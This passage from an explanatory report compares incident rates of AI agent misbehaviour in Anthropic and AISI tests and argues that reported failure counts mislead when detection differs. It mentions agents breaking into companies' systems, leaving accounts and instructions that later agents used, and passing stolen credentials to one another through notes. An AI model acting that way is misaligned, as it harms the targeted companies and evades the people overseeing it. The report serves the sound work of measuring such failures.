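Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. Neither figure estimates how often an agent misbehaves in routine work such as repairing invoices, and the two are not directly comparable. AISI's rate is nearly two thousand times Anthropic's, although the same model, Mythos 5, features in both. AISI had deliberately opened internet access, and some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI also included failed attempts in its count, whereas Anthropic listed break-ins.

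The runs were not independent either. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials to one another through their notes. A single discovery can therefore lead to dozens of bad runs, or to none if no other agent finds it. The number of incidents also depends on how runs are grouped, since Anthropic's four runs against one company could count as one incident or four.

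The failure rate for everyday work is unknown because there is no full count of failures and no total to compare it with. Nobody publishes how many agent sessions run in a sandbox or how many changes companies merge unread. Failures become public only when somebody detects them, understands them and chooses to disclose them, and a dramatic break-in is more likely to become public than a wrong discount.

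Comparisons of reported failures are most misleading when companies differ in how well they detect them. Suppose two companies each have ten boundary failures in a year. One searches its records, finds eight and reports them. The other never searches and reports only one, which it learned of from a customer complaint. Judged by reported failures, the second company's sandbox would appear eight times as safe.
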